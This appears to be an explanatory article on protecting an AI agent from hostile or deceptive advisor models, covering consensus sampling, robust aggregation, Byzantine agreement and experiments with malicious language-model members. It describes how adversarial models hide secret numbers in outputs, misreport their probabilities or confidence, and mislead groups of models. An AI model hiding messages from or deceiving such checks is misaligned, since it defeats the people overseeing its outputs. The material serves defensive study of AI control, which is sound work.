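Suppose there are three models and *s* is 2. Two of the models are safe and answer either A or B, both of which are harmless. The third is adversarial and always gives a harmful answer.

| Answer | Safe model 1 | Safe model 2 | Hostile model | Average of two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
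|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.367 | 68% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.300 | 67% |
| Harmful | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0% |

Each attempt returns A with probability 0.25 and B with probability 0.20, so it succeeds 45% of the time. The agent abstains if all five attempts fail, which happens about 5% of the time. It never returns the harmful answer, whereas an agent that picked a model at random would return it one time in three.

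The agent always rejects an answer if *s* or more models give it zero probability, so an answer needs nonzero probability from at least *n* − *s* + 1 models. Any single model can veto an answer when *s* is 1. If *s* is *n*, the agent accepts everything, which amounts to picking a model at random.

### Why the risk is limited

A model's *risk* is the probability that its answer is harmful. Kalai and colleagues proved that the agent returns a harmful answer with probability at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models.

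Let m(y) be the average of the *s* smallest probabilities that the models give to an answer *y*, and let p(y) be the average over all *n* models. In each attempt, the agent draws *y* with probability p(y) and accepts it with probability m(y)/p(y). Each attempt therefore returns *y* with probability p(y) × m(y)/p(y) = m(y).

For any *s* of the models, the average probability they give *y* is at least m(y), because m(y) uses the *s* smallest values. Summing over all harmful answers shows that one attempt returns a harmful answer with probability at most the average risk of those *s* models. This holds for every group of *s* models, including the safest, so the probability of returning a harmful answer within *R* attempts is at most *R* times the average risk of the safest *s* models.

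Suppose five of seven models each have a one-in-a-million risk of giving a harmful answer, and the other two always give one. With *s* set to 5 and ten attempts, the agent returns a harmful answer at most once in 100,000 requests. If it picked a model at random, it would do so 29% of the time. The agent does not have to recognise harmful answers, but it must not overestimate *s*. With *s* set to 6, the six safest models include one that always gives harmful answers. Their average risk is then about one in six, so the guarantee for ten attempts no longer limits the risk.

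Kalai and colleagues also put a limit on how much the hostile models can influence the result. The outcome is the same as if the agent drew *R* answers from the safe models and let the hostile ones choose whether to return one of them or none. A choice among *R* + 1 options can convey at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits of information. With four attempts (*R* = 4), that is 2.3 bits, and a 20-digit card number takes 67.

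### When the agent abstains

Let *Z* be the sum of m(y) over all possible answers. It is the probability that one attempt succeeds, so the agent abstains with probability

(1 − Z)ᴿ.

*Z* depends on how much the safe models overlap. The *overlap* of two models is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of the two probabilities they give each answer. It is 1 if the models behave identically and 0 if they never give the same answer. The two safe models in the example have an overlap of 0.5 + 0.4, or 0.9. With three models, two of them safe, *Z* is at least half the safe models' overlap, whatever the third does. If that overlap were only 0.2, each attempt could have a 90% chance of failing, and the agent might need 44 attempts to bring its chance of abstaining below 1%.

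Extra attempts weaken the guarantee by less than a factor of *R*. The exact factor is (1 − (1 − Z)ᴿ)/Z, which never exceeds 1/Z. In the example, five attempts multiply the safe models' average risk by at most 2.1.

The limit on risk holds even if most models are hostile, but no such limit on abstention is possible without a safe majority. Any *s* hostile models can force the agent to abstain by giving zero probability to everything the others might produce. The method therefore withstands up to *n* − *s* models that push harmful answers and up to *s* − 1 that try to block good ones. These numbers add up to *n* − 1, as they do for approval thresholds.

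Kalai and colleagues proved that no other way of combining the probabilities can abstain less often without increasing the worst-case factor by which it multiplies risk. Any different rule that answers at least as often must give some answer a higher probability than consensus sampling does. If that answer is harmful and the *s* models least likely to give it are the safe ones, the other rule multiplies their risk by a larger factor.

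### Tests on images and text

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images from Janus-Pro-7B, an openly available model. For each of 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", two sources produced ordinary images and a third hid a 20-digit card number in its image. Consensus sampling with *s* set to 2 never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one attempt, 23% with two, 10% with three and 0% with four.

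The test was easy, and Kalai and colleagues present it only as a check that the method works as predicted. Both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The hostile source gave all its probability to a single picture, which made that picture easy to reject. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of harmful pictures could be as high as 12%.

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, tried consensus sampling on language models with unwanted habits. In one test, they trained two models to end each answer with a joke, but taught one to begin its answers with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". With *s* set to 1, consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, because each model almost always began with a word the other would not have used.

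In another test, one of four models had learned to give bad medical advice and the other three had learned to give good advice. With *s* set to 1, consensus sampling answered only 2 of 80 medical questions. With *s* set to 3, it answered 78, and one of the answers was bad. But the three good models had learned from the same data and differed only in the randomness of their training, so their answers probably overlapped far more than those of models from different companies would.

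### Long answers

Even similar models overlap very little on long answers, because small differences accumulate. Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of language models on separate parts of one dataset and compared each pair's probabilities for the next *token* (a word or part of a word). On average, the larger pair differed by 0.228 bits per token, which corresponds to an overlap of about 85%. If these overlaps multiplied, the overlap on a 100-token answer would be about one in seven million. The true figure can be higher, because a difference at one token can offset a difference at another.

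One remedy is to look for agreement on each token instead of on the whole answer. Narang and colleagues did this with the "Eagle:" and "Topaz:" models. For each possible next token, they took the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescaled these values to add up to 1. The combined model answered every request, kept the joke in 305 of 320 answers and never used either opening word.

This makes the method much more useful, but the guarantee weakens with every token. At 0.228 bits per token, the factor by which the rule can multiply a safe model's risk reaches 2¹¹⁴ after 500 tokens. A safe model has only a 2⁻⁶⁷ chance of producing a particular 67-bit secret, but multiplying this by 2¹¹⁴ gives a limit far above 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the risk. The calculation is more favourable for copyright, because a safe model's chance of reproducing a protected text also shrinks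 with each token, and by more than 0.228 bits.

Kalai and colleagues suggest making the models write more similarly. For example, several large models could give short hints to one small, trusted model, which would then write the answer. Lack of overlap is also less of a problem for short, tightly specified answers, such as a chemical formula or a yes or no.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits risk to a multiple of the safe models' risk, so it is useful only if their risk is tiny. Adam Kalai says that today's models might have a 5% chance of giving in to a user who tries to get around their safety training, and a limit ten times as high would mean little. He expects the method to be more useful against hidden messages and deliberate security holes, which a safe model should almost never produce.

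Consensus sampling is also a poor substitute for a majority vote when honest advisors often err. Suppose five honest models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.8, and two saboteurs always give the wrong answer. On a single attempt with *s* set to 5, the agent gets the right answer 48% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time, and otherwise abstains. If it keeps trying until it accepts an answer, it is wrong 29% of the time, compared with 26% for a majority vote when the honest models' errors are independent.

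Shared flaws can be worse. Suppose two safe models each make the same mistake 10% of the time, and their good answers never coincide. If a hostile third model never gives any of these answers, the mistake is the only answer the agent can return. If allowed five attempts, the agent abstains 77% of the time and is wrong whenever it answers. This does not violate the guarantee, which limits how often the agent returns a harmful answer but not the share of its answers that are harmful.

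The risk also grows with repeated use. An agent with a one in 100,000 risk of giving a harmful answer to each request could have a 63% chance of giving at least one harmful answer across 100,000 independent requests. A hostile model that can leak 2.3 bits per answer could in principle spread a 67-bit number over 29 answers. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) points out that the related copyright guarantee offers no protection against a user who sends many prompts.

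Finally, the agent has to know the true probabilities. Suppose a hostile model always gives a harmful answer but reports only a one-in-a-million chance of giving it, the same as the safe models. All the probabilities then look equal, so the agent accepts the answer. To prevent this, the agent should run the models itself or verify the numbers another way. Many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities.

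### Always giving an answer

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, object that consensus sampling abstains too often to be practical. Their alternative, *Reliable Consensus Sampling*, makes the same *R* attempts but records the rejected answers. If every attempt fails, it shortlists up to *s* rejected answers, choosing those that had the highest chances of acceptance. For each shortlisted answer, it adds up the *n* − *s* highest probabilities that the models gave it, then returns the answer with the largest total.

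The last step is meant to stop hostile models from blocking good answers by giving them very low probabilities. But a hostile model can give its own answer a probability of 1, which makes that answer more likely to be chosen if it reaches the shortlist. In the three-model example, this happens if at least four of the five rejected answers came from the hostile model. Reliable Consensus Sampling then returns the harmful answer on about 1.7% of all requests, while ordinary consensus sampling never does.

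The proof by Cui and colleagues limits the risk to *R* times the safe models' average risk, plus

(1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ,

where ρ is the probability that the final step returns a harmful answer. They argue that the extra term becomes negligible as *R* grows. However, if *Z* is one in seven million, 20 attempts almost always fail, and the extra term is practically equal to ρ, which the proof does not limit. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the models agree least, which is when ordinary consensus sampling would abstain.

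Cui and colleagues report that their method raised the "safe rate" from 20% to 83% in simulations with a minority of hostile models. The safe rate is the share of requests that end with an answer from a safe model, so an abstention counts as a failure. Ordinary consensus sampling abstained on 72% of requests and returned a hostile model's answer on 8%, while the new method never abstained but returned a hostile model's answer on 17%. When the hostile models colluded, that share rose from 16% to 32%.

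The new method does better when only answered requests are counted. Under collusion, safe models supplied 68% of its answers, compared with about 9% for ordinary consensus sampling. But the source of an answer is a poor measure of harm, because a hostile model can also propose an answer that the safe models would have given.

Kalai and colleagues describe a more cautious way to abstain less. The agent multiplies every acceptance probability by 2ᴸ, capped at 1, and the limit on risk rises by the same factor. In the three-model example, doubling the acceptance probabilities reduces abstention from 5% to 0.4%, and the agent still never returns the harmful answer. The agent can still abstain, so this method alone is not enough if it must always answer. But if abstaining is safe, the agent has little reason to give an answer without a guarantee instead.

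## Medians and trimmed means for numerical advice

Advisors seldom give the same numerical estimate, but an agent can put their estimates in order or average them. Suppose five advisors estimate the probability that an action will injure somebody. Four honest ones say 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and a hostile one says 0.99. The *mean* is 0.226, more than four times the highest honest estimate. The *median*, which is the middle value once the estimates are in order, is 0.04. A *trimmed mean* leaves out the same number of values at each end and averages the rest. Leaving out 0.02 and 0.99 gives a trimmed mean of 0.04 as well.

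If the hostile advisor says 0 instead, the mean falls to 0.028, and the median and the trimmed mean are both 0.03. The honest advisors' average is 0.035, and the median and the trimmed mean stay within 0.005 of it whatever the hostile advisor says.

### The breakdown point

A rule's *breakdown point* is the share of reports an adversary must control to push the result arbitrarily far from the honest ones. One report is enough to do this to a mean, but moving a median that far takes half of them.

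If at most *m* of 2*m* + 1 reports are hostile, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest reports. At least *m* + 1 reports, counting the median itself, are no higher than the median, so at least one of them is honest. Likewise, at least one honest report is no lower than the median. The argument fails once hostile reports are a majority, as it does for votes. When every report is zero or one, the majority vote is the median.

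Having fewer adversaries narrows the range in which the median can fall. With two among seven advisors, it lies between the second-lowest and second-highest of the five honest estimates. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) shows that in large pools, if honest reports follow a normal distribution and an adversary corrupts a small share ε of them, the median moves by at most about 1.25ε standard deviations.

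A trimmed mean that drops the *k* highest and *k* lowest reports stays within the range of the honest reports when at most *k* reports are hostile. If a hostile report above that range survived the trimming, the *k* reports dropped at the top would have to be hostile too, making *k* + 1 hostile reports, which is more than the assumed limit.

### When trimming is the best possible rule

Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, treat choosing an aggregation rule as a game. A rule maker chooses how to combine the experts' reports into a probability. An opponent called nature then chooses how the honest experts' errors are correlated and what the adversaries say. The adversaries know the truth and can see the honest reports. The rule maker tries to minimise regret, which here means the expected loss beyond that of an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest reports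 and knows how they are correlated.

In the main theorem, every expert answers yes or no, all honest experts are equally accurate, and the loss is the absolute difference between the forecast and the truth. If *k* of the *n* experts are adversaries, the best rule drops the *k* lowest and *k* highest answers and averages the rest. When *x* experts say yes, the forecast is

(x − k)/(n − 2k),

or 0 if this is negative and 1 if it is above 1.

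Suppose two of seven advisors are saboteurs, honest advisors are right 80% of the time, and safe and unsafe actions are equally common. The rule then puts the probability of danger at 0 after two or fewer warnings, 1/3 after three, 2/3 after four, and 1 after five or more. The five honest advisors give an average of four warnings about an unsafe action. Even if the saboteurs give none, the forecast averages at least (4 − 2)/3 = 2/3, so the expected loss is at most 1/3. The same bound holds for safe actions by symmetry.

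No rule can guarantee a smaller loss. For example, all five honest advisors might warn about two thirds of unsafe actions, and only two of them about the rest. For safe actions, there might be no honest warnings two thirds of the time and three the rest of the time. Honest advisors would then be right 80% of the time. If the saboteurs warn about every safe action and no unsafe one, the agent always sees either five warnings or two, and its best guess from either number is wrong a third of the time. The ideal forecaster, who sees only the honest reports, would never be wrong.

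A majority vote can do worse than a trimmed mean. Suppose only three of the five honest advisors warn about half of the unsafe actions, and all five warn about the other half. The two saboteurs can then make the majority wrong half the time. But when the honest advisors' errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 26% of the time, while the trimmed mean's expected loss is still 33%. The theorem is therefore a reason to use trimming when an agent knows nothing about how its advisors' errors are correlated. In Guo and Kong's test with 100 image classifiers and added adversaries, a majority vote did about as well as a randomised form of trimming.

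When answers are equally common and accuracy is *p*, the worst-case regret is (1 − γ)(1 − p)/(1 − 2γ), where γ is the share of adversaries. At 80% accuracy, regret is 20% with no adversaries, 24% with one in seven and 33% with two in seven. The size of the pool does not matter, because in the worst case additional honest advisors repeat the errors of the others. If γ exceeds 37.5% at this accuracy, the best rule ignores the advisors and always gives the same answer. This is also the limit for a majority vote with independent errors.

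The agent also has to choose *k* without knowing how many saboteurs there are. If it drops two answers at each end when there is only one saboteur, its worst-case regret rises from 24% to 30%. If it drops one at each end when there are two saboteurs, regret rises from 33% to 40%.

The theorem does not cover the five risk estimates, because its experts only answer yes or no. Guo and Kong show that a single adversary can make the reports useless when experts report probabilities and some know more than others. Suppose one expert knows the truth and says 100%, an adversary says 0%, and everyone else knows nothing and says 50%. Nobody can tell from these reports which of the first two is the adversary, so the best forecast is 50%, however many other experts there are.

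### Advice with many components

Some advice consists of thousands of numbers. In *distributed learning*, several machines train one AI model, each on its own data. In every round, each machine sends a *gradient*, a list of numbers indicating how to adjust the model's parameters, and a server combines the lists. If the server averages them, one hostile machine can set the result to any list of numbers.

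The server could take the median of each number separately, which gives the *coordinate-wise median*. Each component stays within the range of the honest advisors' values, but the combination may be one that no honest advisor would accept. If three advisors each recommend spending the whole budget on a different project, the coordinate-wise median is zero for all three projects.

Small errors also add up across components. If an adversary shifts each of *d* components by the same small amount, the result moves √d times that amount, or 100 times for 10,000 components. The *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, has the same weakness. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) shows that its error can grow with √d if the hostile reports all lie in the same direction. The older Tukey median avoids this growth but takes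 exponentially long to compute. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) improved on efficient methods that tolerate a constant share of corrupted data in any number of dimensions. But according to *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025), such methods assume on the order of d/ε² reports, where ε is the corrupted share. That is about a million reports for 10,000 components and 10% corruption.

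*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) introduced *Krum*, which selects one whole report instead of building a new one from parts. For each report, Krum adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, where *f* is the number of adversaries to withstand. It then returns the report with the lowest total. In the opening example, 0.03 and 0.04 tie for the lowest total, so Krum would return one of them. *MultiKrum* averages the several reports with the lowest totals.

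In 2018, researchers showed that methods based on distance can miss a large change in a single component. If honest reports have 10,000 independent components, two of them typically lie about 141 standard deviations apart. A hostile report can shift one component by 30 standard deviations and increase its distance from the others by less than 3%. *Bulyan* addresses this problem by using Krum repeatedly to select candidates and then trimming each component. Malkani (2026) notes in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* that withstanding f adversaries requires at least 2f + 3 reports with Krum and 4f + 3 with Bulyan. A pool of seven can therefore withstand two adversaries with Krum but only one with Bulyan.

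### Hostile reports that look normal

All these rules limit the influence of unusual reports, so they offer little protection against a hostile report that looks ordinary. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) observes that such a filter's effectiveness depends on how far the hostile report falls outside the spread of the honest ones. For example, the saboteur who reported 0.99 could have moved the median just as far by reporting 0.05.

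Suppose five of seven advisors put a risk at 0.02 and the other two put it at 0.12. If the two who said 0.12 are hostile, the honest advisors all agree, and a rule that withstands two adversaries should return 0.02. But the hostile advisors may instead be two of the five who said 0.02. The honest advisors' average is then 0.06, but the rule still returns 0.02 because the reports are the same.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure this kind of error with a *robustness coefficient* κ. It limits the squared distance between a rule's result and the honest average to κ times the honest reports' variance. No rule can have a κ below

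f/(n − 2f),

which is 2/3 for two adversaries among seven advisors and exactly what the example gives. Measured this way, the coordinate-wise median no longer gets worse with dimension, because the honest spread grows as well.

The guarantees for actual rules are much weaker than this limit. When two of seven advisors are adversarial, formulas in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) give a κ of 6.7 for the trimmed mean and 11.1 for the geometric median. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) lowered the figure for Krum from 10 to 9.7 and gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. When MultiKrum averages five of the seven reports, its true κ is between 2.7 and 7.1.

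One way to reduce the error is to replace each report with the average of its n − f nearest reports, including itself, before applying a rule. Allouah and colleagues proved that this reduces κ to the order of f/n, the best possible. But *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that this averaging takes more computation and can lower the breakdown point.

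Honest disagreement also limits what a model can learn over many rounds. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, proved that the squared gradient remaining after training can be on the order of

κG²/(1 − κB²),

and that no better general guarantee is possible for rules with a given κ. *G* measures how much honest gradients differ even when their average is zero, and *B* measures how quickly their differences grow with that average. Averaging each machine's gradients over time removes the error due to random noise but not the error due to real differences in the machines' data. Such differences also lower the breakdown point from 1/2 to 1/(2 + B²), as Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) showed in *Robust Distributed Learning*. If *B* is 1, a third of the machines can ruin the result.

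A hostile report that looks normal can do more harm to a median than to a mean. Malkani simulated four hospitals training a model to detect heart disease, where one hospital sent updates one standard deviation away from the average of the honest updates. Accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital fell by 9.5 percentage points with the coordinate-wise median but hardly changed with plain averaging.

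### The cost to honest outliers

Robust rules can do harm even when every advisor is honest, because they discount honest advisors whose estimates are unusual. If all seven advisors in the example with two high estimates are honest, their average is 0.049, but a rule that withstands two adversaries still has to return 0.02. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) uses reports like these to prove that preparing for more adversaries than there are makes the result less accurate.

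Malkani compared Krum with plain averaging on breast cancer data from six regions. A model scored 100 if it ranked every comparable pair of patients correctly by survival, and about 50 if it ranked them at random. With no attacker, plain averaging scored 82.0 and Krum scored 69.0. Krum gave Canada, which had 40 patients in the training data, 4.4 times an equal share of influence, and it never selected the South.

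Both large and small advisors can lose influence under a median. On skin images from six centres, the median gave the largest centre, which held 53% of the training images, less than half an equal share of influence. On the heart data, the smallest hospital lost influence. Weighting reports by the amount of data lets a centre with more than half the data decide the median alone.

Another method, *centred clipping*, limits how far each report can pull the result without discarding any. In Malkani's tests without attackers, it came within 0.2 points of plain averaging on the cancer and skin data. But it gave less protection than the median on the cancer data, where an attack by the largest region caused a loss of 8.7 points with clipping and 3.6 with the median.

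In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem among auditors who check whether an AI model treats two groups of people equally. Each auditor tests the model on its own cases and reports how often each group gets a positive decision. With 20 honest auditors and no adversaries, the median wrongly cleared a moderately unfair model in 15% of runs, and the trimmed mean did so in 20%. Adding between 1 and 19 adversaries raised these figures to 46% and 71%.

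Biswas and colleagues instead compare each auditor's reports with that auditor's own earlier ones, so an honest auditor with unusual cases loses little influence. Their method never judged the moderately unfair model to be fair, even when 49% of the auditors were hostile. However, the simulated adversaries were inconsistent because they kept adjusting their numbers to cancel out the honest reports, and an auditor who lies consistently is harder to detect with this method.

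An outlier may also be the only advisor who knows something important. Suppose four engineers who have read a bridge's plans put the risk of collapse at 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and a fifth, who has found a crack, puts it at 0.99. The median is 0.04, the same as when the fifth advisor was a saboteur. The agent cannot distinguish the two cases using the numbers alone, but it can ask the fifth engineer where the crack is and check.

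## Reaching agreement among advisors when some are hostile

An agent can collect a report from each advisor and combine the reports itself, or the advisors can exchange messages until they agree on an answer. Sometimes the advisors have to agree, for example when seven computers each control part of an aircraft and must all act on the same decision. Reaching agreement is harder than combining reports, because a hostile advisor can tell one colleague that an action is safe and another that it is dangerous.

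### The Byzantine generals problem

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, present the difficulty as a story about an army. Several generals surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. The loyal ones must all follow the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. The loyal generals could follow the majority opinion, but only if they all count the same opinions. The problem therefore comes down to how one general, the commander, can send an order to the others, the lieutenants, so that two conditions hold:

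1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

Three generals cannot guarantee both conditions if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat. The second condition requires the first lieutenant to attack. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second lieutenant truthfully reports the order to retreat to the first, who receives the same messages as before and so must attack again. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey the commander's direct order to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then act differently, violating the first condition.

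The argument extends to larger groups. If some method let six generals withstand two traitors, three generals could use it by each playing two of the six parts. One traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the method would also work for three generals, which is impossible. The same reasoning rules out any method for between three and 3f generals with *f* traitors, so the generals need

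n ≥ 3f + 1.

Seven advisors can therefore reach agreement if two of them are hostile, but not if three are. An agent that counts their votes itself can tolerate three hostile advisors, if the honest ones never make mistakes. Lamport and colleagues showed that the limit on reaching agreement stays the same when agreement only has to be approximate, with the loyal generals attacking within ten minutes of one another.

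Among four generals, the loyal ones can still reach agreement if one of the four is a traitor. The commander sends an order to the three lieutenants, who tell one another what they received, and each follows the majority of the three versions. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two correct versions out of three. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal and end up with the same three versions, so they reach the same result. With more traitors, the lieutenants also have to pass on what the others reported to them. With seven advisors, two of them traitors, one order takes 156 messages, and it takes 1,092 for all seven to distribute their votes. The honest advisors then have the same list of votes, but the majority on that list can still be wrong.

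### Signatures and delays

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that, without digital signatures, three computers cannot tolerate a faulty one among them, although engineers had generally assumed they could. It also showed that signatures reduce the number of computers needed to tolerate f faulty ones to 2f + 1.

A lieutenant cannot alter a signed order when passing it on. If a traitorous commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants discover this when they compare them. They then hold the same two orders and can apply the same fixed rule, such as retreating when orders conflict. Lamport and colleagues proved that signatures let the loyal generals agree on a commander's order however many traitors there are. But a signature proves who cast a vote, not that the vote is honest, so a majority vote still needs an honest majority, which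 means at least 2f + 1 advisors when f are hostile.

These methods also assume that an advisor can tell when a message is missing. Suppose messages may take arbitrarily long, and two of six advisors are hostile. Advisors 1 and 2 think an action is safe, 3 and 4 think it is unsafe, and messages between the two pairs are slow. The hostile advisors, 5 and 6, tell the first pair "safe" and the second pair "unsafe". Each honest pair then has four matching votes and nothing from the other two advisors. Those two might be hostile and never reply, so the pair must decide without them, and the two honest pairs reach opposite decisions. Signatures would expose the hostile advisors only after the decisions were made. *On the Validity of Consensus* (2023) proves that with unreliable timing and *n* at most 3f, advisors can solve only trivial versions of the problem, in which some answer is acceptable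 whatever the honest advisors propose.

### A pool that advises one agent

An agent that collects the reports itself avoids the stricter bound, because each advisor sends a single report to the agent and so cannot send conflicting reports to different recipients. Lamport and colleagues note that even a majority vote needs all the working computers to use the same input. The agent should therefore give every advisor the same question and the same evidence. If a hostile inspector sends some advisors a photograph of a sound bridge and others a photograph of a cracked one, honest advisors can disagree without making a mistake.

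The stricter bound applies again if several agents must act alike on the advice, because an advisor can then report "safe" to one agent and "unsafe" to another. Advisors who talk privately can give each other conflicting reports in the same way. The agent can prevent this by relaying every message to all the advisors, so that they all see the same text.

### Language models that never settle

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether a group of language models can agree on a number. Each honest member started with a random number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer one result to another. In every round, the members proposed numbers, gave reasons and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as a success if all honest members held the same number and one of them had started with it.

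Without any hostile members, the groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. A simple program in which all members announce their numbers and adopt the smallest would succeed every time. The larger of two Qwen3 models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs, compared with 33.3% for groups of 16. Warning the larger model that hostile members might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were.

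Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile members to eight honest ones. Even one made agreement collapse, although hostile members had to send everyone the same message. The groups usually ran out of time and seldom settled on an invalid number, so the hostile members mainly harmed liveness, the ability to reach a decision. Stopping required votes from two thirds of the group, so with four hostile members, all eight honest ones had to vote to stop. The experiment used small models and one hostile strategy, so stronger models may do better.

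### Six "malicious" members out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of seven language models often gave correct results even when six members were malicious, far more than the one-third bound allows. In a first test, where all members could communicate with each other, the majority was right on nine of ten maths questions.

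However, the "malicious" members were a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, with the same instructions to solve the problem as the honest member, GPT-4o-mini, so they were not hostile. Zheng and colleagues chose the ten questions to distinguish between the two models. Even so, the seven members' average accuracy before they communicated was 63%, so the six weaker ones must have averaged at least 57%.

In a second test, only the one honest member started with the right answer. Each member could adopt an answer from a more confident neighbour, and a classifier measured confidence from the models' internal activity. All seven members ended up with the right answer on every question. A saboteur, however, would not have switched to the right answer. An agent also cannot measure confidence this way in an advisor that sends only text.

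The bound also concerns a different situation, in which a lieutenant can learn the commander's order only from messages, and any order might be the real one. A model, by contrast, can work out the answer to a maths problem itself. If honest members always solved the problem correctly, they would agree without exchanging messages, however many members were hostile. But five honest advisors who are each right 80% of the time all give the same answer on only 33% of questions, so they still have to communicate to agree.

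Advisors can reach agreement by checking a proposed answer, even when finding one themselves is too hard. *Quick Order Fairness* (2021) describes a form of agreement in which every member can run the same test on a proposed answer and honest members accept only answers that pass. According to *Make Every Word Count* (2022), this condition requires only n > f, where n is the number of members and f is the number who may be hostile, so one honest member is enough. The result assumes that messages are signed and arrive on time, and that no wrong answer can pass the test.

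### When hostile members overstate their confidence

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, retested the confidence method with members that gave wrong answers and claimed complete confidence in them. They compared it with a defence in which each member scores the others' answers itself, discards up to three that score lower than its own, and revises its answer using the rest. The table shows results after six rounds in groups of seven whose members could all communicate with each other. In the first three rows, the group had four strong honest members, two weaker honest ones and one hostile one. In the last row, it had four strong members and three hostile ones.

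| Questions (strong model) | Strong members before discussion | Majority, using stated confidence | Majority, using members' own scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems (GPT-4o-mini) | 81% | 43% | 80% |
| 30 common-sense questions (GPT-5) | 83–85% | 17% | 83% |
| AIME 2025 maths contest (Qwen3-4B-Thinking) | 74–78% | 0% | 77% |
| HMMT-25 maths contest (GPT-5.6-sol) | 100% | 10% | 93% |

The defence prevented the collapse, but in these tests the group did no better than a strong member alone. In the last row, the four strong members were right on every question before the discussion, so a vote on the first answers would have scored 100%. The defence needs 91 calls to the models, while a vote needs seven. The defence did better with smaller models on another maths test, where strong members started at 68% and the majority reached 74%.

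Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the defence depends on how well members can judge answers. An overconfident member may score correct answers low and discard them. Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of hostile behaviour, in groups of seven and nine.

### One deceptive member in a mixture of models

Some systems pass advice through several layers of models. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested a system in which three models answered a question, three more revised the answers, and a seventh wrote the final response. This setup raised the final model's score from 38.1% to 49.2% on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares responses with those of a reference model. Making one of the three revisers deceptive lowered the score to 37.9%.

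The damage was greater when the final model had no way to check the other models' claims. In a reading test, it had no access to the passage, and each of the other models had only part of it. The honest models had the right answer but could only argue for it. One deceptive model reduced accuracy from about 93% to 44%. One hostile member in seven is well within the one-third bound, but the bound guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists, and this system did not use one.

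The best defence sorted the last three reports into two groups by similarity and discarded the smaller group. It restored accuracy to 82% on the reading test and recovered the full AlpacaEval score. Like a trimmed mean, it would also discard an honest report that differed from the others, and it would keep the wrong reports if two of the three revisers were deceptive.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) found that a group's structure also affects how well it tolerates faulty members. Performance fell by 5.5% when one member directed two others who could talk to each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. Letting members challenge one another's work and adding an inspector to correct messages recovered up to 96.4% of the errors, though the inspector must itself be honest.

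### Discussion or separate reports

Even among honest models, discussion often adds little to a vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared discussion with voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a model. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% accuracy. A majority vote on the copies' separate answers averaged 76.9%, and discussion averaged at most 73.8%.

Choi and colleagues explain this by modelling each member's belief as an urn of balls. Suppose a member's urn holds four balls for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, so the member answers correctly 80% of the time. Each answer the member hears adds a ball of the same kind. Five answers from equally accurate members add four right balls and one wrong ball on average, so the member's expected accuracy stays at 80%. Discussion can change individual beliefs, but on average it doesn't make them more or less accurate.

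Saboteurs break this balance by adding wrong balls to every honest member's urn. If five such members talk with two saboteurs who always give the wrong answer, each urn gains two more wrong balls per round. The honest members' expected accuracy falls from 80% to 67% after one round, 60% after two and 55% after three. If everyone had voted on separate reports instead, the saboteurs would have had only their own two votes.

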